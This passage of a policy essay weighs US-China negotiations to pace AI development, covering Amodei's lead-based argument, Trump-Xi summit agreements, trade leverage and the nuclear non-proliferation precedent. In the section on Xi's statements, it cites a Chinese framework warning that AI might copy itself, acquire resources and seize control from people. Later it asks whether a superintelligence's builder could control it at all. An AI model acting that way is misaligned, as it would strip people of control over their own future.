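Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow AI only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard explains. The leader in the race model follows almost the same rule. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous because Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and because China, if it avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily.

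The rule leaves little time. The best Chinese models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best American ones, and Amodei thinks it would take an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, so American companies can't get that time by themselves. Anthropic hopes tighter export controls will lengthen the lead to one to two years. The alternative is for China to slow down as well.

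Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

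### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could stop a misunderstanding from leading to an attack, which matters if the two countries are considering sabotage.

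Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends a 2024 promise by Xi and President Biden to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy wouldn't affect the agreement.

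China's account puts more weight on the risk of losing control of AI. Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Chinese officials had warned in a 2024 AI safety framework that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. In July 2026 Xi called for shared international rules and technical standards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe any safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on.

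These statements are some evidence that China's leaders see superintelligence as a threat to themselves as well as an opportunity. A ruling party that wants to control everything has reason to fear a machine it can't control. But China gave up nothing by making these statements, and a country that is behind has another reason to favour rules that would restrain the country ahead. Xi's words would be stronger evidence if China offered to let inspectors into its data centres.

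(Trump's own calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" are easy to misread. His administration now uses that term for AI in general.)

Chips were the main source of friction. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the unresolved disputes. A trade truce between the countries lasts only until 10 January 2027. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal would test the new goodwill.

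### Using trade to get a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China won't sign an agreement to pace AI development if it would leave China permanently in second place. They conclude that any deal must restrain both countries, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade if China refuses one.

The payoff table shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China most fears coming second, so it prefers to race whatever the United States does. If racing also brought trade losses worth more than one point, racing would score less than 3 when the United States obeyed and less than 1 when it raced, so China would do better by obeying in both cases. But the losses would fall only on China, so the United States would need its own reason to keep the agreement, and China would want to know what that reason was.

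The premise about second place is a problem for Amodei's plan, which would keep export controls in force while the United States and China negotiate. China would be agreeing to slow down while the American lead stayed the same or grew. A restriction helps in bargaining only if the other side can end it by making a deal, and Washington hasn't offered to relax the chip rules in exchange for limits on training. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Washington could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly, but a course somewhere between the two is more likely.

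It is also unclear how much pressure the United States can apply. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, so threatening to withhold them would achieve little. Wider trade restrictions would hurt China more, but they would also hurt American consumers, and China could retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals, as it has before. Bessent says the United States doesn't want to separate the two economies. Chinese leaders may reasonably doubt that Washington would carry out a threat that would do so much damage to the American economy.

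### The nuclear precedent

Governments have tried before to limit the spread of a dangerous technology by controlling a physical ingredient. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested bombs promised to work towards disarmament.

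In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, about twenty years after it started up the reactor that supplied the plutonium. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Iraq stayed in the treaty but violated it, and inspectors didn't discover how far it had got until after the Gulf War.

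The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and many countries never wanted a bomb. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to give up their programmes. That is the closest precedent for Goldstein and Salib's idea, but China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence.

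The nuclear regime was very effective at delaying the spread of nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent every new nuclear power, and a single failure might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence. It also let the strongest powers keep their bombs, whereas a halt to superintelligence would have to start with the two leading countries. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it objected to one rule for the five recognized nuclear powers and another for everybody else. Other governments would have a similar complaint about a treaty run by the United States and China, though those two would at least have to obey the same limit.

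| | Material for a bomb | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large plants that few countries have | A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan |
| Everyday uses | Almost none at weapons grade | Chatbots, advertising, science and much else |
| Owners | Governments and a few licensed operators | Five companies hold 71% of capacity; many others hold the rest |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235, by the inspectors' standard | Unknown, and falling every year for any given ability |
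| Copying the result | Every new bomb takes new material | Anyone with the file can copy a trained model |

Inspectors have an easier job with uranium than with AI chips because uranium has a grade that can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%, so a country can run reactors for decades without holding uranium that would explode. Inspectors still watch enrichment plants closely because most of the work of enrichment is already done at 5%. AI chips have no equivalent safe grade, since an H100 that answers customers' questions can be used to train a forbidden model the same day.

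The amount of material needed matters even more in the long run. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb takes, and better designs have reduced it only modestly. If the amount had fallen threefold a year, as the computing needed for a given AI ability may be doing, a bomb that took 25 kilograms would have taken less than half a gram ten years later. No inspection system could have coped with amounts that small. The comparison therefore supports a hardware limit for the first several years, but much less after that.

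The missile treaties Amodei cites are a better model for pacing, because they restrained the two leading powers. But after the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile. A cap on computing would similarly encourage developers to get more out of every operation.

Fear helped negotiators limit nuclear weapons, because everyone knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. AI has produced nothing comparable, and the incidents of 2026 killed nobody. Governments might become much more willing to accept limits on AI after a disaster, if they could recover from it.

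### The price of a limit that works

The most serious drawback of a limit, even one that everyone obeyed, may be its threat to liberty. A register of data-centre chips intrudes on few people, but as methods improve, a treaty with a fixed definition of dangerous AI would have to cover smaller and smaller machines. Officials might eventually want to know what people run on their computers at home. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, only extremely thorough policing could prevent it. He also warned that the surveillance involved could entrench a tyrant.

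A ban on research would also raise legal problems. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged American export rules on encryption software, an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never settled the question, but a law against publishing AI methods would face the same challenge.

Limits also favour whoever is ahead when they take effect. If only a few licensed companies may train large models, they face less competition from newcomers, which is why Sacks objects to a cartel. Under a treaty, the governments that guarded the monitored data centres would control most of the world's AI computing and could decide who used it and for what. Anthropic says the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents.

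A limit could make people forgo enormous benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to roughly 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, that threshold would be about 0.7 points.

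By this measure, someone who thinks superintelligence carries even a 5% risk of extinction should accept a delay of a year or two if it removes a good part of that risk. A thirty-year halt is harder to justify, because it would have to cut the risk by about 2 percentage points on the first assumption and 22 on the second. The calculation counts only people alive today, which makes delay look worse than it would to someone who also cares about future generations. It also ignores what existing models and specialised medical systems, which most proposals would not restrict, could do in the meantime.

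Investors would lose money too, and they can lobby. In September, Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, according to Karpf. That is about a quarter of annual world economic output. A limit that let companies keep serving customers would protect much of their present revenue, but these valuations depend on models that don't exist yet. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that money isn't the only consideration.

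### Which path is more likely to end in tyranny?

Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, respond to fears of such abuse by arguing that an unchecked race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because its winner might control a superintelligence. If the winner couldn't control it, nobody else could either.

Without a limit, a race to build AI could also subject people to surveillance. Governments that treat AI as a decisive weapon would probably guard their laboratories, watch their researchers and hunt for spies. They would have the same reasons for secrecy as under a treaty, but no foreign inspectors to see what they were doing.

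The reply is weakest if several countries and companies reach superintelligence at about the same time. They might then check one another, as great powers have often done, with no single winner. This is plausible because the leading models in 2026 differ only slightly. But if AI research is accelerating, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability, and the balance would be hard to keep.

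How easily people could undo each mistake seems more important. In a democracy, voters or courts can end a chip register, and a country can leave a treaty. Surveillance that starts as a temporary measure often lasts, and people in an authoritarian state couldn't vote to end it. Dissidents have outlived many police states, but nobody knows whether they could outlive one that controlled a superintelligence.
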